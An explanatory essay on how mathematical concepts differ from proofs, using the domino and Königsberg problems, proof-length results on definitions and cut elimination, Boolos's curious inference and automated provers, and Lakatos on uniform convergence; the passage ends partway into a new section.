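# Creating mathematical concepts and proving theorems: what automated provers do and do not capture

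## What is the difference between solving a problem and creating a concept?

Mathematics grows when mathematicians prove theorems and when they invent the concepts that theorems are about. Somebody had to think of prime numbers before anybody could ask how many there are. Some computer programs check proofs line by line, and others, built on the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now find proofs that people had sought for decades. Mathematicians still argue about whether such programs can also invent worthwhile concepts, and that debate depends on what proving and inventing concepts each involve and how far they can be separated.

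A definition fixes the meaning of a word. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point; one of the usual axioms for whole numbers is that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. A proof derives a new statement from axioms, definitions and earlier results by steps of pure logic, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. A lemma is a theorem that mathematicians prove on the way to a bigger one and then reuse. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove. Fermat's claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2 was a conjecture for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

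Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has most of these ingredients. The lemma is that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor. If we multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime divisor by the lemma. That prime cannot be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains every prime. Understanding the proof requires the concept of a prime, but the proof doesn't show how a person might come up with that concept.

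### A chessboard with two corners missing

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The dominoes have exactly the right total area, since 62 squares remain.

Most people start by laying dominoes. They fail, usually with a couple of squares left over, and learn very little because each attempt rules out only one of a huge number of arrangements. Asvin G.'s *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* uses the puzzle to make the point that a solver who thinks only in terms of placements can only try another placement. Because the board is finite, a computer could check every arrangement and find that none works. But that result would cover only this one board, and it wouldn't explain why the dominoes don't fit or show what happens on a ten-by-ten board.

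The proof uses the colours of the squares. Neighbouring squares on a chessboard differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. A full board has 32 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, which 31 dominoes cannot cover.

The puzzle's rules do not mention colour, and it would be the same puzzle on a plain wooden board. The solver would then have to invent the notion of colour by numbering the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and calling a square white if its row and column numbers add up to an even number and black otherwise. An experienced solver might know to look for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same whatever moves one makes. Asvin G. observes that this general advice does not pick out the invariant, which the solver has to find in the particular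 problem.

The colouring in Black's puzzle also shows that dominoes cannot cover the board after the removal of any two squares of the same colour, corners or not. If one black and one white square are removed, a covering always exists, as Ralph Gomory showed in a proof published in 1973. He drew a closed loop that passes once through all 64 squares, moving only between neighbours. The colours alternate along the loop, so removing a black and a white square leaves stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover end to end. When more than two squares are missing, equal numbers of black and white squares do not guarantee a covering.

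Shmuel Winograd found a proof that does not use colour. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. Those dominoes cover an odd number of the second row's eight squares, which leaves an odd number, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third row. The same reasoning applies at all seven boundaries between rows, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd total of vertical dominoes. Applied to columns, it gives an odd total of horizontal dominoes. The two totals add up to an even number, but the board needs 31 dominoes, so it cannot be covered. Like the colouring proof, Winograd's counts something that is not in the puzzle's statement instead of examining whole arrangements.

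### The bridges of Königsberg

The Prussian city of Königsberg stood on a river that divided it into four areas of land, one of them an island, joined by seven bridges. Leonhard Euler had heard that some people thought it impossible to take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and that others were unsure. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he presented his answer on 26 August 1735 and published it in 1741. Janet Heine Barnett's *Early Writings on Graph Theory* (2005) gives much of the paper in English with a commentary, so readers can follow Euler's steps in their original order.

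Euler first considered listing every possible route and checking each one, but rejected this method. The list would be laborious for seven bridges and hopeless for many more, and most of it would be irrelevant. He wanted to learn whether a route existed without searching for one.

For this he devised a notation. He called the areas A, B, C and D, with A for the island, and wrote AB for a crossing from A to B, and ABD if the walker then went on to D. Every crossing adds one letter to the starting letter, so a walk over seven bridges takes eight letters. Euler then asked how often each letter has to appear. If a single bridge leads to an area, a walker who crosses it either leaves that area or arrives there, so the letter appears once. If three bridges lead there, the letter appears twice, and if five do, three times. In general, an odd number k of bridges requires (k + 1)/2 appearances, wherever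 the walk begins.

| Area | Bridges | Times the letter must appear |
|---|---|---|
| A (the island) | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 |

Nine letters do not fit into a string of eight, so nobody can take the walk.

Euler then considered areas with an even number k of bridges, where the letter appears k/2 times, or once more if the walk begins there. That gave him a rule for any town. He tried it on an invented town with fifteen bridges and six areas, which have 8, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 6 bridges. These require 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 16 letters, one more than the number of bridges, so a route exists, and he wrote one out.

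A shorter version of the argument is now standard. A walker who passes through an area uses up two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be the start or end of the walk, so there can be at most two such areas. Königsberg has four, so the walk is impossible there. Mathematicians now call the areas vertices, the bridges edges, the arrangement a graph, and the number of edges that meet at a vertex its degree. In these terms, a graph that is all in one piece has a walk that crosses every edge exactly once if and only if it has zero or two vertices of odd degree. Euler stated without proof that a walk always exists when this condition holds.

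Euler had no word for degree, although Asvin G. credits him with the new vocabulary of graph, vertex and degree. In his paper, Euler expressly defined the number of times a letter must occur, a quantity later mathematicians had little use for. He also never drew the picture of dots and lines that textbooks print beside his name. As Robin Wilson noted in a lecture at Gresham College (2023), the picture seems to have first appeared in an 1892 book of mathematical recreations.

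Euler did have the count of bridges at each area, which he wrote in a separate column of his working. He noticed that the entries add up to twice the number of bridges, because every bridge has two ends. The number of areas with an odd count must therefore be even, so a town can't have exactly one or three of them. Euler wanted this fact to get a quicker rule, but it is a theorem about degree, not walking, and it is hard to see who would have asked the question before someone had started counting bridges area by area.

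### Problem solvers and theory builders

Problem solving here means settling a question already stated in existing vocabulary, by a proof or a counterexample. Theory building means creating and organising the definitions, general results and questions of a subject. Timothy Gowers used this contrast to sort mathematicians in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, and offered two statements as a test. The first is "The point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better." The second is that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Gowers wrote that most mathematicians see some truth in both, but few agree equally with each.

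Gowers used Michael Atiyah as his example of a theory builder. Atiyah told an interviewer in 1984 that he practically never began with a particular problem, but moved around, talked to people, and followed up whatever emerged. For a problem solver, Gowers chose Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of problems and solutions and much less theory. Gowers added that he was describing their priorities, and that nobody does only one kind of work.

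Other mathematicians have made a similar distinction. In *Indiscrete Thoughts*, Gian-Carlo Rota contrasted problem solvers, who care only that a solution is correct and is the first one found, with theorizers, who think only the definitions will last. The University of Oklahoma's *Gian-Carlo Rota (1932-1999)* reproduces the passage in simplified wording. Freeman Dyson's *Birds and Frogs*, a lecture published in 2009, divides mathematicians into birds, who delight in concepts that unify distant parts of mathematics, and frogs, like Dyson himself, who solve problems one at a time.

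Gowers was a problem solver defending his side against the charge that it produces a heap of unconnected results. His best example is a short proof by Erdős. Take N points and join every pair with a red or blue line. If N is large enough, there must be some k points whose connecting lines all have the same colour. The problem is to find how large N can be before this becomes unavoidable. Erdős coloured each line by the toss of a coin instead of designing a colouring. A group of k points has k(k − 1)/2 lines, so the chance that they all come out the same colour is 2 divided by 2 to the power k(k − 1)/2. Multiplying this by the number of groups of k gives the expected number of one-coloured groups. If that is below 1, some colouring must have none, and the calculation shows that N can be as large as 2 to the power k/2.

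Erdős introduced no new definition for this. Other mathematicians learned from it to try choosing a structure at random when the best one looks as if it ought to be evenly spread out. Gowers argued that loose principles of this kind organise combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, much as great general theorems organise other subjects. Some of these principles can be stated precisely, but doing so requires definitions. For example, Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma is roughly the statement that every large graph breaks up into a few random-looking pieces, and making it precise requires defining what it means for the edges between two sets of points to look random.

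### Understanding as the product

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, doubted that mathematical progress should be measured by counting theorems. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he caricatured the popular picture, in which mathematicians start from basic structures and axioms, state questions about them as formal propositions, and look for a chain of deductions that proves or disproves each one. One gap he pointed out is that this picture does not explain where the questions come from. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and to measure their success by whether people think more clearly as a result. In a 2010 MathOverflow reply to a discouraged student, quoted in David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, he was blunter: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems,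 by themselves."

Thurston's main evidence was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubt about the result; mathematicians were unhappy because they had an answer but did not understand it. Rota responded similarly in a 1985 interview quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Asked whether the computer had settled the question, he replied "Not really" and added that a problem is interesting only when it leads to ideas. But some mathematicians did doubt the proof. Barnett reported in 2005 that many still did not accept it as valid because nobody could check it directly.

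Thurston also had a stake in the matter. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article against speculative mathematics, and one of their examples was his work on geometrization, which offered a grand insight without a full published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) complains that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this. The dispute helps to explain why he put so much weight on ideas over finished proofs, though it does not make him wrong.

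Thurston observed that mathematicians sometimes find a word, such as "group" or "manifold", that replaces a long technical description. He thought such a word might or might not mark a new insight among experts, who could already have the idea without it, but that it made the idea far easier to pass on. Euler, for example, had the idea of degree without a word for it. A concept can also be richer than its definition. Thurston listed seven ways to think of the derivative, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, and what one sees of a curve under increasingly powerful microscopes, and warned that the differences begin to vanish once each is written as a formal definition.

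### Why the line is blurred

Both worked examples combine the two activities Gowers distinguishes, problem solving and theory building. People started with a puzzle they could state in everyday words and solved it by inventing a concept, without setting out to build a theory of coloured boards or of degrees. *Assumption Digging in Euclidean Geometry* (2021) classes Euler's creation of graph theory as problem solving and theory building in about equal measure. Gowers chose graph theory as his model of a problem-solving subject because anyone can grasp at once what a graph is. That is true now, but Euler's readers had neither the word "graph" nor the picture of one.

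Bessis, who worked in algebra and topology before he left academic research, regards a theorem in an unpublished preprint as his second-best result, although it took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions as the key ingredient in settling a well-known conjecture in his field, the result that made his name. This is one mathematician's account of his own work, in an essay arguing that the profession undervalues definitions, but it shows how a concept created for one theorem can also help solve an existing problem. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, as saying that definitions are what he cares about most, but that "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". Scholze thinks one has to find the problems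 on which mathematicians cannot make progress without them.

Solving a problem and creating a concept differ in how anyone can tell that the work has succeeded. A proof is either correct or not. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), a new framework has no single moment when it is shown to succeed; if it is good, it keeps turning up in other branches and other mathematicians adopt it, and if not, they leave it alone. Readers of Euler's proof about the Königsberg bridges could check the same day that nine is more than eight, but it took much longer than his lifetime for "degree" to become a word that every student of graphs learns in the first lesson.

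### Proof assistants and language-model provers

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules. The main example is Lean. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because the program can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

A language-model prover looks for proofs with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It may write in ordinary mathematical prose or in a formal language such as Lean. In the simplest case, the user just types in the problem. For example, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a question by Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years, and the model produced a correct proof less than a page long.

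## If every definition can be eliminated, why do definitions matter?

Euler settled the Königsberg problem without a word for degree, and nobody strictly needs one. If a word is defined exactly, you can replace it with its definition wherever it occurs, and every theorem remains a theorem. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive mathematics from logic in *Principia Mathematica*, accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), they called definitions "strictly speaking, typographical conveniences". But the encyclopedia's *Notes to Definitions* quotes them as also writing that a definition may express "a notable advance", and that the definitions were the most important part of what followed. Both remarks can be true, because a proof that stays correct without its definitions may become too long for anyone to write down.

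### Two conditions on a definition

An explicit definition introduces a new symbol as an abbreviation for an expression in the existing vocabulary. Logicians require it to be eliminable, meaning that every statement containing the new symbol is provably equivalent to one in the old vocabulary. They also require it to be conservative, meaning that any statement in the old vocabulary that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it.

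For example, we can restate "there is a prime greater than 100" without the word "prime" as "there is a number p greater than 100 such that, whenever d × k = p, d is either 1 or p".

Some stipulations that look like definitions fail these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of calling x a G if x is greater than y and less than 10, with y left open. Then 5 is a G if y is 4 but not if y is 7. The stipulation therefore lets one prove a contradiction, from which everything follows, including false statements in the old vocabulary. Replacing y with 3 removes the problem. Before defining a name by a description, one has to prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Otherwise, anyone could write "let P be the largest prime" and so prove that a largest prime exists, which Euclid's argument refutes.

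The proof that a proper definition meets both conditions is short. Suppose H(x) abbreviates a condition φ(x) in the old vocabulary. H can be eliminated from a statement by replacing every H(t) with φ(t), renaming variables if they clash. For conservativeness, suppose a proof uses H but ends in a statement A that does not contain it. Making the same replacement in every line leaves the old axioms unchanged, because they do not contain H. It turns the definition, "H(x) if and only if φ(x)", into "φ(x) if and only if φ(x)", which is true by logic alone. The logical steps remain valid because they depend only on the form of the statements, and the replacement is the same throughout. The last line is still A, so the result is a proof of A in the old vocabulary.

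### The cost of writing everything out

The argument shows that a proof without the definition exists, but it does not limit how long that proof is. For example, let x₀ be a symbol and f a function that takes two inputs. Define x₁ as f(x₀, x₀), x₂ as f(x₁, x₁), and so on up to x₅₀. All fifty definitions fit on a page. Each one doubles the number of copies of x₀, so x₅₀ written out in full contains 2⁵⁰ copies, or about 10¹⁵. Writing one copy per second would take more than 35 million years.

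A group of mostly French mathematicians, writing under the pen name Nicolas Bourbaki, set out in a textbook to build mathematics up from set theory. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, calculated that their definition of the number 1 has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols when every abbreviation is removed, enough to fill more than a million books of 1,000 pages. In the 1970 edition, which defines ordered pairs instead of taking them as basic, it has about 2 × 10⁵⁴.

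Bourbaki's definition of 1 is enormously long when written out in full because of the way they expressed "there is". To state that there is an x with property R, they formed a term meaning roughly "an x with property R, if any exists", and put it into R wherever x occurred. That term contains R, so R is copied into itself once for every occurrence of x, and this happens again at each further "there is". Mathias pointed out that another definition of 1 in the same system, as a set with a member that equals all its members, takes only 176 symbols, so the length comes from the particular definition Bourbaki used.

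The explosion is often avoidable even without choosing a different definition. To make a claim about x₅₀, one can write that there are things y₁ to y₅₀ such that y₁ = f(x₀, x₀), y₂ = f(y₁, y₁), and so on, and that the claim is true of y₅₀. This takes about fifty short clauses and no defined symbols, with the variables serving as temporary names.

Defined relations need a cleverer trick, which *The quantifier complexity of polynomial-size iterated definitions in first-order logic* (Buss and Johnson, 2010) illustrates with paths in a graph. Let T₀(x, y) mean that x and y are the same vertex or that an edge joins them. Let T₁(x, y) mean that there is a vertex z with T₀(x, z) and T₀(y, z), define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. Then Tₙ(x, y) means that a path of at most 2ⁿ edges connects x and y. Each definition mentions the previous relation twice, so writing Tₙ out in full doubles the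 length n times. But one can also write T₁(x, y) as "there is a z such that, for every u, if u is x or y, then T₀(u, z)". This mentions T₀ only once, so each further step adds a fixed amount to the length.

First-order logic is the standard logic in which "for all" and "there is" range over individual objects. In *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, Avigad (2001) proved that in any first-order theory that proves there are at least two objects, definitions can be eliminated with only a polynomial increase in proof length, so a proof of length n grows to at most some fixed power of n. Abbreviation alone therefore saves relatively little, at least when one counts only symbols.

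For human readers it can save much more. *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, by the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, quotes the topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen, who apologised for the abstract language in one of his papers and then challenged readers to translate the proof of one theorem out of that language and try to explain the result to someone else.

### Lemmas and what it costs to remove them

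Once people have a word such as "prime", they prove general facts about primes and reuse them. These lemmas can shorten proofs far more than abbreviation does. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen described the use of a lemma as a rule of inference called the cut. If a lemma A follows from some assumptions, and C follows from A and some other assumptions, then C follows from the combined assumptions alone. Gentzen proved that anything provable in pure logic can be proved without cuts.

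Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a version of the argument. One moves a cut up through the proof until it reaches the steps that put the lemma together on one side and take it apart on the other. If the lemma is "B and D", cuts on B and on D can replace the cut on the whole statement. If the lemma is "for every x, B(x)" and the proof only needs it for x = 7, a cut on B(7) is enough. The new cuts are on simpler statements, and statements cannot keep getting simpler forever, so the process ends. However, if a proof uses a lemma ten times, removing the cut leaves ten copies of the lemma's proof, and these may contain further lemmas that need copying too.

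Every statement in a cut-free proof is part of an assumption or the conclusion, apart from the particular terms substituted into it, so the proof can't introduce a notion from outside. If the assumptions of the chessboard puzzle mentioned only squares and dominoes, a cut-free proof could use only those notions, much like the solver who keeps trying placements.

An example from *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) shows how lemmas shorten proofs. Suppose that an object a has some property, and that whenever x has it, f(x) has it too. We want to prove that applying f to a 2⁵⁰ times gives an object with the property. The direct proof uses the rule 2⁵⁰ times, as every cut-free proof must. A shorter proof begins with the lemma that the property passes from any x to f(f(x)). Using this lemma twice proves a second lemma, which covers four applications of f, and using the second twice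 proves a third, which covers eight. The fiftieth lemma covers all 2⁵⁰ applications, and each lemma takes only a few steps to prove.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that eliminating cuts can lengthen proofs by much more than one exponential. A tower of exponentials is a number such as 2^(2^(2^2)), which is 65,536. A tower of five 2s is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has nearly 20,000 digits. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, built a sequence of theorems whose proofs with cuts grow only in proportion to their place in the sequence. No tower of fixed height bounds the length of their cut-free proofs.

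Orevkov's theorems have premises about a relation that behaves like v + 2ʸ = w. One premise covers the case y = 0, where w is the next number after v. Another states that adding 2ʸ twice amounts to adding 2 to the power y + 1. The conclusion is that there is a chain of numbers in which each is 2 to the power of the one before. In the sixth theorem, the chain runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ and then 2 to the power of that. This theorem has a 253-line proof that uses lemmas. Many automated provers use resolution, a method without lemmas of this kind, and a resolution proof of the theorem needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses.

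These theorems were built to make lemmas look indispensable, so they don't show how much lemmas shorten proofs in ordinary mathematics. Aryal measured about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean, counting the intermediate claims inside each proof as cuts. The proofs use 74% of these claims only once, and those claims organise the argument but do not shorten it. But some proofs have hundreds of nested claims and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without them. Nobody could write out these longer versions, so Aryal computed their sizes by storing each repeated piece once and counting how often it occurs.

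Aryal also measured 26,000 proofs from a library written by OpenAI's models. About 40% of them would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The comparison favours Mathlib, because its contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them. But the OpenAI proofs also contain more intermediate claims than those in two projects with a more similar purpose, which people wrote to formalize one particular result. A prover that is free to state lemmas won't necessarily choose ones that save work.

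### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published "A Curious Inference", a short problem that cannot be solved in practice without a concept that its statement does not contain. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out the problem and two versions of the solution. It has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s(1), for every n.
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x.
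3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x.
4. D(1).
5. If D(x), then D(s(x)), for every x.

The conclusion to prove is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))). s(x) can be read as the next number after x, although the premises do not require this. D can be any property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next.

The function f grows very fast. In the first row below, it doubles x, and each later row repeats the operation of the row above. For example, f(2, 4) is twice f(2, 3).

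| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 2s |

In the next row, f(5, 3) already equals f(4, 4), the tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger still.

The direct proof starts from D(1), applies the fifth premise to get D(2), then D(3), and continues up to f(5, 5). Each step is trivial, but the proof has far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos proved that every derivation of the conclusion in a standard system of first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols. He concluded that no creature or machine, real or imagined, could write one out in full.

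Ordinary lemmas don't shorten the first-order proof to a practical length. At worst, removing the lemmas from a proof produces one whose length is a tower of 2s about as high as the original proof is long. If a proof with lemmas had fewer than f(4, 4) symbols, its lemma-free version would have at most about f(3, f(4, 4)) steps. By the third premise, this equals f(4, 5), which is far smaller than the f(5, 5) steps of the direct proof. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the lemma that would help can't be expressed in first-order logic because it refers to properties in general.

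In second-order logic, "for all" and "there is" can range over sets or properties as well as objects, and by the comprehension principle, any condition one can write down determines a set. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). We can then define N as the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, and it is contained in every other inductive set. So to prove that everything in N has some property, it is enough to show that 1 has it and that whenever x has it, so does s(x).

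By the fourth and fifth premises, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D. It remains to show that f(5, 5) is in N. The number 5 is in N because it comes from 1 by four applications of s. So it is enough to prove that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are, which takes one induction inside another.

The claim holds for n = 1 because f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N, and whenever f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, s(x)), which equals s(s(f(1, x))). Now suppose the claim holds for some n and every x in N. Then f(s(n), 1) is s(1), which is in N. If f(s(n), x) is some z in N, then by the third premise f(s(n), s(x)) equals f(n, z), which is in N because the claim holds for n. So the claim holds for s(n), and therefore for every n in N.

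The proof does not involve computing f(5, 5). Ketland divided the proof into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle quickly verified each one.

Boolos's conclusion already followed from his premises in first-order logic, so the stronger logic only made the proof shorter. Ketland quotes a 1936 result by Kurt Gödel showing that a stronger logic can do more in arithmetic. Moving up one level, for example from quantifying over numbers to quantifying over sets of numbers, makes some previously unprovable statements provable and gives others much shorter proofs. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof at the lower level is longer than g applied to the length of their shortest proof at the higher level. Removing lemmas lengthens a proof by at most a tower of exponentials that can be calculated from the proof, but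 no computable function limits how much longer proofs can become without a stronger principle for forming concepts.

### Frege on fruitful definitions

The set N goes back to Gottlob Frege, who created much of modern logic. In 1879 he used the same device to define what it means for one thing to follow another in a series, by referring to every property that passes along the series. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he explained why he thought some definitions achieve more than others. Many definitions list characteristics, as when we define a square as a rectangle with equal sides. If we picture concepts as areas on a plane, such a definition uses existing boundary lines to mark out where areas overlap. Frege thought that more fruitful definitions draw new boundary lines, and that nobody can see in advance everything that will follow from them. He said the consequences are contained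 in the definitions as plants are contained in their seeds, not as beams are contained in a house.

Frege's example was the continuity of a function. A function f is continuous at a point a if, for every distance ε greater than 0, there is a distance δ greater than 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. The choice of δ depends on ε, so the definition is not a list of separate characteristics.

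The word "continuous" can still be eliminated by writing out the condition in its place. The old vocabulary already determines which functions satisfy the condition, so in one sense the boundary existed before anyone drew it. It is new only in the sense that one can't get it by combining areas that already have names. In lecture notes from 1914, Frege himself called definitions logically dispensable. This is compatible with his claim that definitions can be fruitful if the fruitful part is the condition and not the word that abbreviates it. The hard part was thinking of putting "for every ε" before "there is a δ", which someone could have done without naming the result.

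Unlike "continuous", "N" can't abbreviate a longer phrase in the first-order vocabulary of Boolos's premises, because that vocabulary can't express the condition for belonging to N.

### How would anyone find the right definition?

None of these results explains how to find a useful definition. Venkatesh quotes the mathematician Edward Huntington, who described a system of axioms with symbols that can be read as "and" and "not". A later theorem in the system uses a new symbol for "or", where "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". Huntington asked why anyone had thought this combination deserved a name when the axioms allow endlessly many others. "Mathematics as such gives no answer to this question," he wrote, and assigned it to philosophy.

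The theorems about proof length compare proofs that use a given definition or lemma with proofs that do not. A concept has to exist before anyone can measure how much it shortens proofs. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* describes a method that finds lemmas automatically, but the method compresses a complete proof that uses no lemmas, and nobody could ever supply such a proof for Boolos's problem.

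In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested how much of Boolos's solution automated provers could find by themselves. The provers could reason about sets and properties, but none solved the problem without help. The researchers then added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for the relation that holds between x and y when f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, a prover called E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds, including the lemmas that Boolos had worked out by hand. Two other provers also succeeded within the five-minute limit. When the two definitions were combined into one, E needed 0.2 seconds.

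Benzmüller and colleagues called the missing step "shorthand invention". They explained that such provers largely search for cut-free proofs and have little ability to propose new sets to reason about. They suggested that when a problem defines a function step by step, as Boolos's does, the prover should define the smallest inductive set and try to show that the function's values stay inside it. They developed this method by studying a problem whose solution Boolos had published 35 years earlier, and left testing it on other problems for later work.

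## What makes one definition better than another?

Huntington's question about "or" applies to every definition. We can logically define a whole number as "blue" if it is prime or ends in 4. That definition is just as eliminable and conservative as the definition of a prime, but nobody has any use for it. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried to explain what it lacks, and we can test their explanations on definitions that have had time to succeed or fail.

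### Concepts that come out of failed proofs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64, published as a book in 1976) that mathematicians usually state a theorem, attempt a proof, run into a counterexample, and change their definitions in response, rather than settling the definitions first. Most of the book is an imaginary classroom discussion of Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make whatever that step needs a condition of the theorem, rather than save the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. He called concepts found this way proof-generated. His other main example was uniform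 convergence.

In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem about infinite sums of functions. He assumed that each term is a continuous function of x and that, for each x, the sum of the first n terms, sₙ(x), approaches a limit s(x) as n grows. He concluded that s is continuous too. To prove it, he split s(x) into sₙ(x) and a remainder rₙ(x). He argued that a tiny change in x makes only a tiny change in sₙ(x), because sₙ is a sum of finitely many continuous functions. The remainder is tiny when n is large, so its change is tiny too. Therefore a tiny change in x makes only a tiny change in s(x).

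Joseph Fourier's work on heat already contained counterexamples to Cauchy's theorem that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. One is the series cos x − (1/3) cos 3x + (1/5) cos 5x − …. Every term is continuous, but the sum is π/4 for every x between −π/2 and π/2 and jumps to −π/4 just beyond π/2. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that a similar series of sines was an exception to the theorem. He then restricted himself to power series, where he could prove continuity, and did not repair Cauchy's argument.

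Philipp Seidel repaired it in 1847. He reasoned that if the theorem has exceptions, the proof must rely on an assumption that nobody had stated, and he went through the proof to find it. An example simpler than Fourier's shows where the assumption lies. Let sₙ(x) = xⁿ, for x from 0 to 1. The limit is 0 for every x below 1, but it is 1 at x = 1, so it jumps there. For x below 1 the remainder has size xⁿ, and the number of terms we need to get it below 1/10 depends on x:

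| x | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |

Cauchy's proof needs a single n that makes the remainder small at 1 and at all the points near it. No such n exists here, because the number of terms needed grows without limit as x approaches 1. Uniform convergence rules this out by requiring that, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for every x and every n ≥ N. In ordinary convergence, "for every x" comes before "there is an N", so N may depend on x.

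The proof works with the new condition. We can choose an n for which sₙ is within ε/3 of s everywhere. Since sₙ is continuous, sₙ(x) is within ε/3 of sₙ(a) once x is close enough to a. The distance from s(x) to s(a) is then at most ε/3 + ε/3 + ε/3 = ε.

Seidel's route to uniform convergence fits Lakatos's account closely, but other people reached the concept differently. Christoph Gudermann remarked in 1838 that some series converge at the same rate throughout, and his student Karl Weierstrass used uniform convergence in work on power series in 1841. Neither was trying to repair Cauchy's theorem. Lakatos later argued that Cauchy, who reasoned with infinitely small quantities, may have meant a stronger condition than modern readers assume, under which the theorem is correct.

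A failed proof also doesn't determine which concept to adopt. For example, a function that is 0 except for a triangular spike of height 1 between 0 and 1/n converges to 0 everywhere as n grows, because the spike moves past every fixed x. The limit is continuous, but the convergence is not uniform because the spike always has height 1. Uniform convergence is therefore stricter than the theorem needs. In 1883 Cesare Arzelà found a weaker condition that holds exactly when the limit is continuous, but analysis students still learn uniform convergence.

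One reason is that uniform convergence also makes other theorems true. If continuous functions converge uniformly on an interval, the areas under their graphs converge to the area under the limit. If we make the spike 2n high, its area is always 1, while the area under the limit is 0. Arzelà's condition is exactly what Cauchy's theorem needs, but it is less useful elsewhere. The taller spikes satisfy it, for example, so it doesn't guarantee that areas converge correctly.

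Lakatos's view that concepts change as people use them seems to conflict with the logician's view that a definition fixes a concept once and for all. Schlimm (2011), in *Mathematical concepts and investigative practice*, argued from historical cases that each view describes an important part of mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians needed both in this case, since Seidel could find the hidden assumption only because Cauchy's theorem was definite enough to be wrong.

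### A definition that looks arbitrary

Mathematicians often call a definition "natural" or "right". In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, the philosopher Jamie Tappenden asks whether such praise describes the mathematics or only how convenient the definition is for its users. He examines this question through a definition that looks like a trick.

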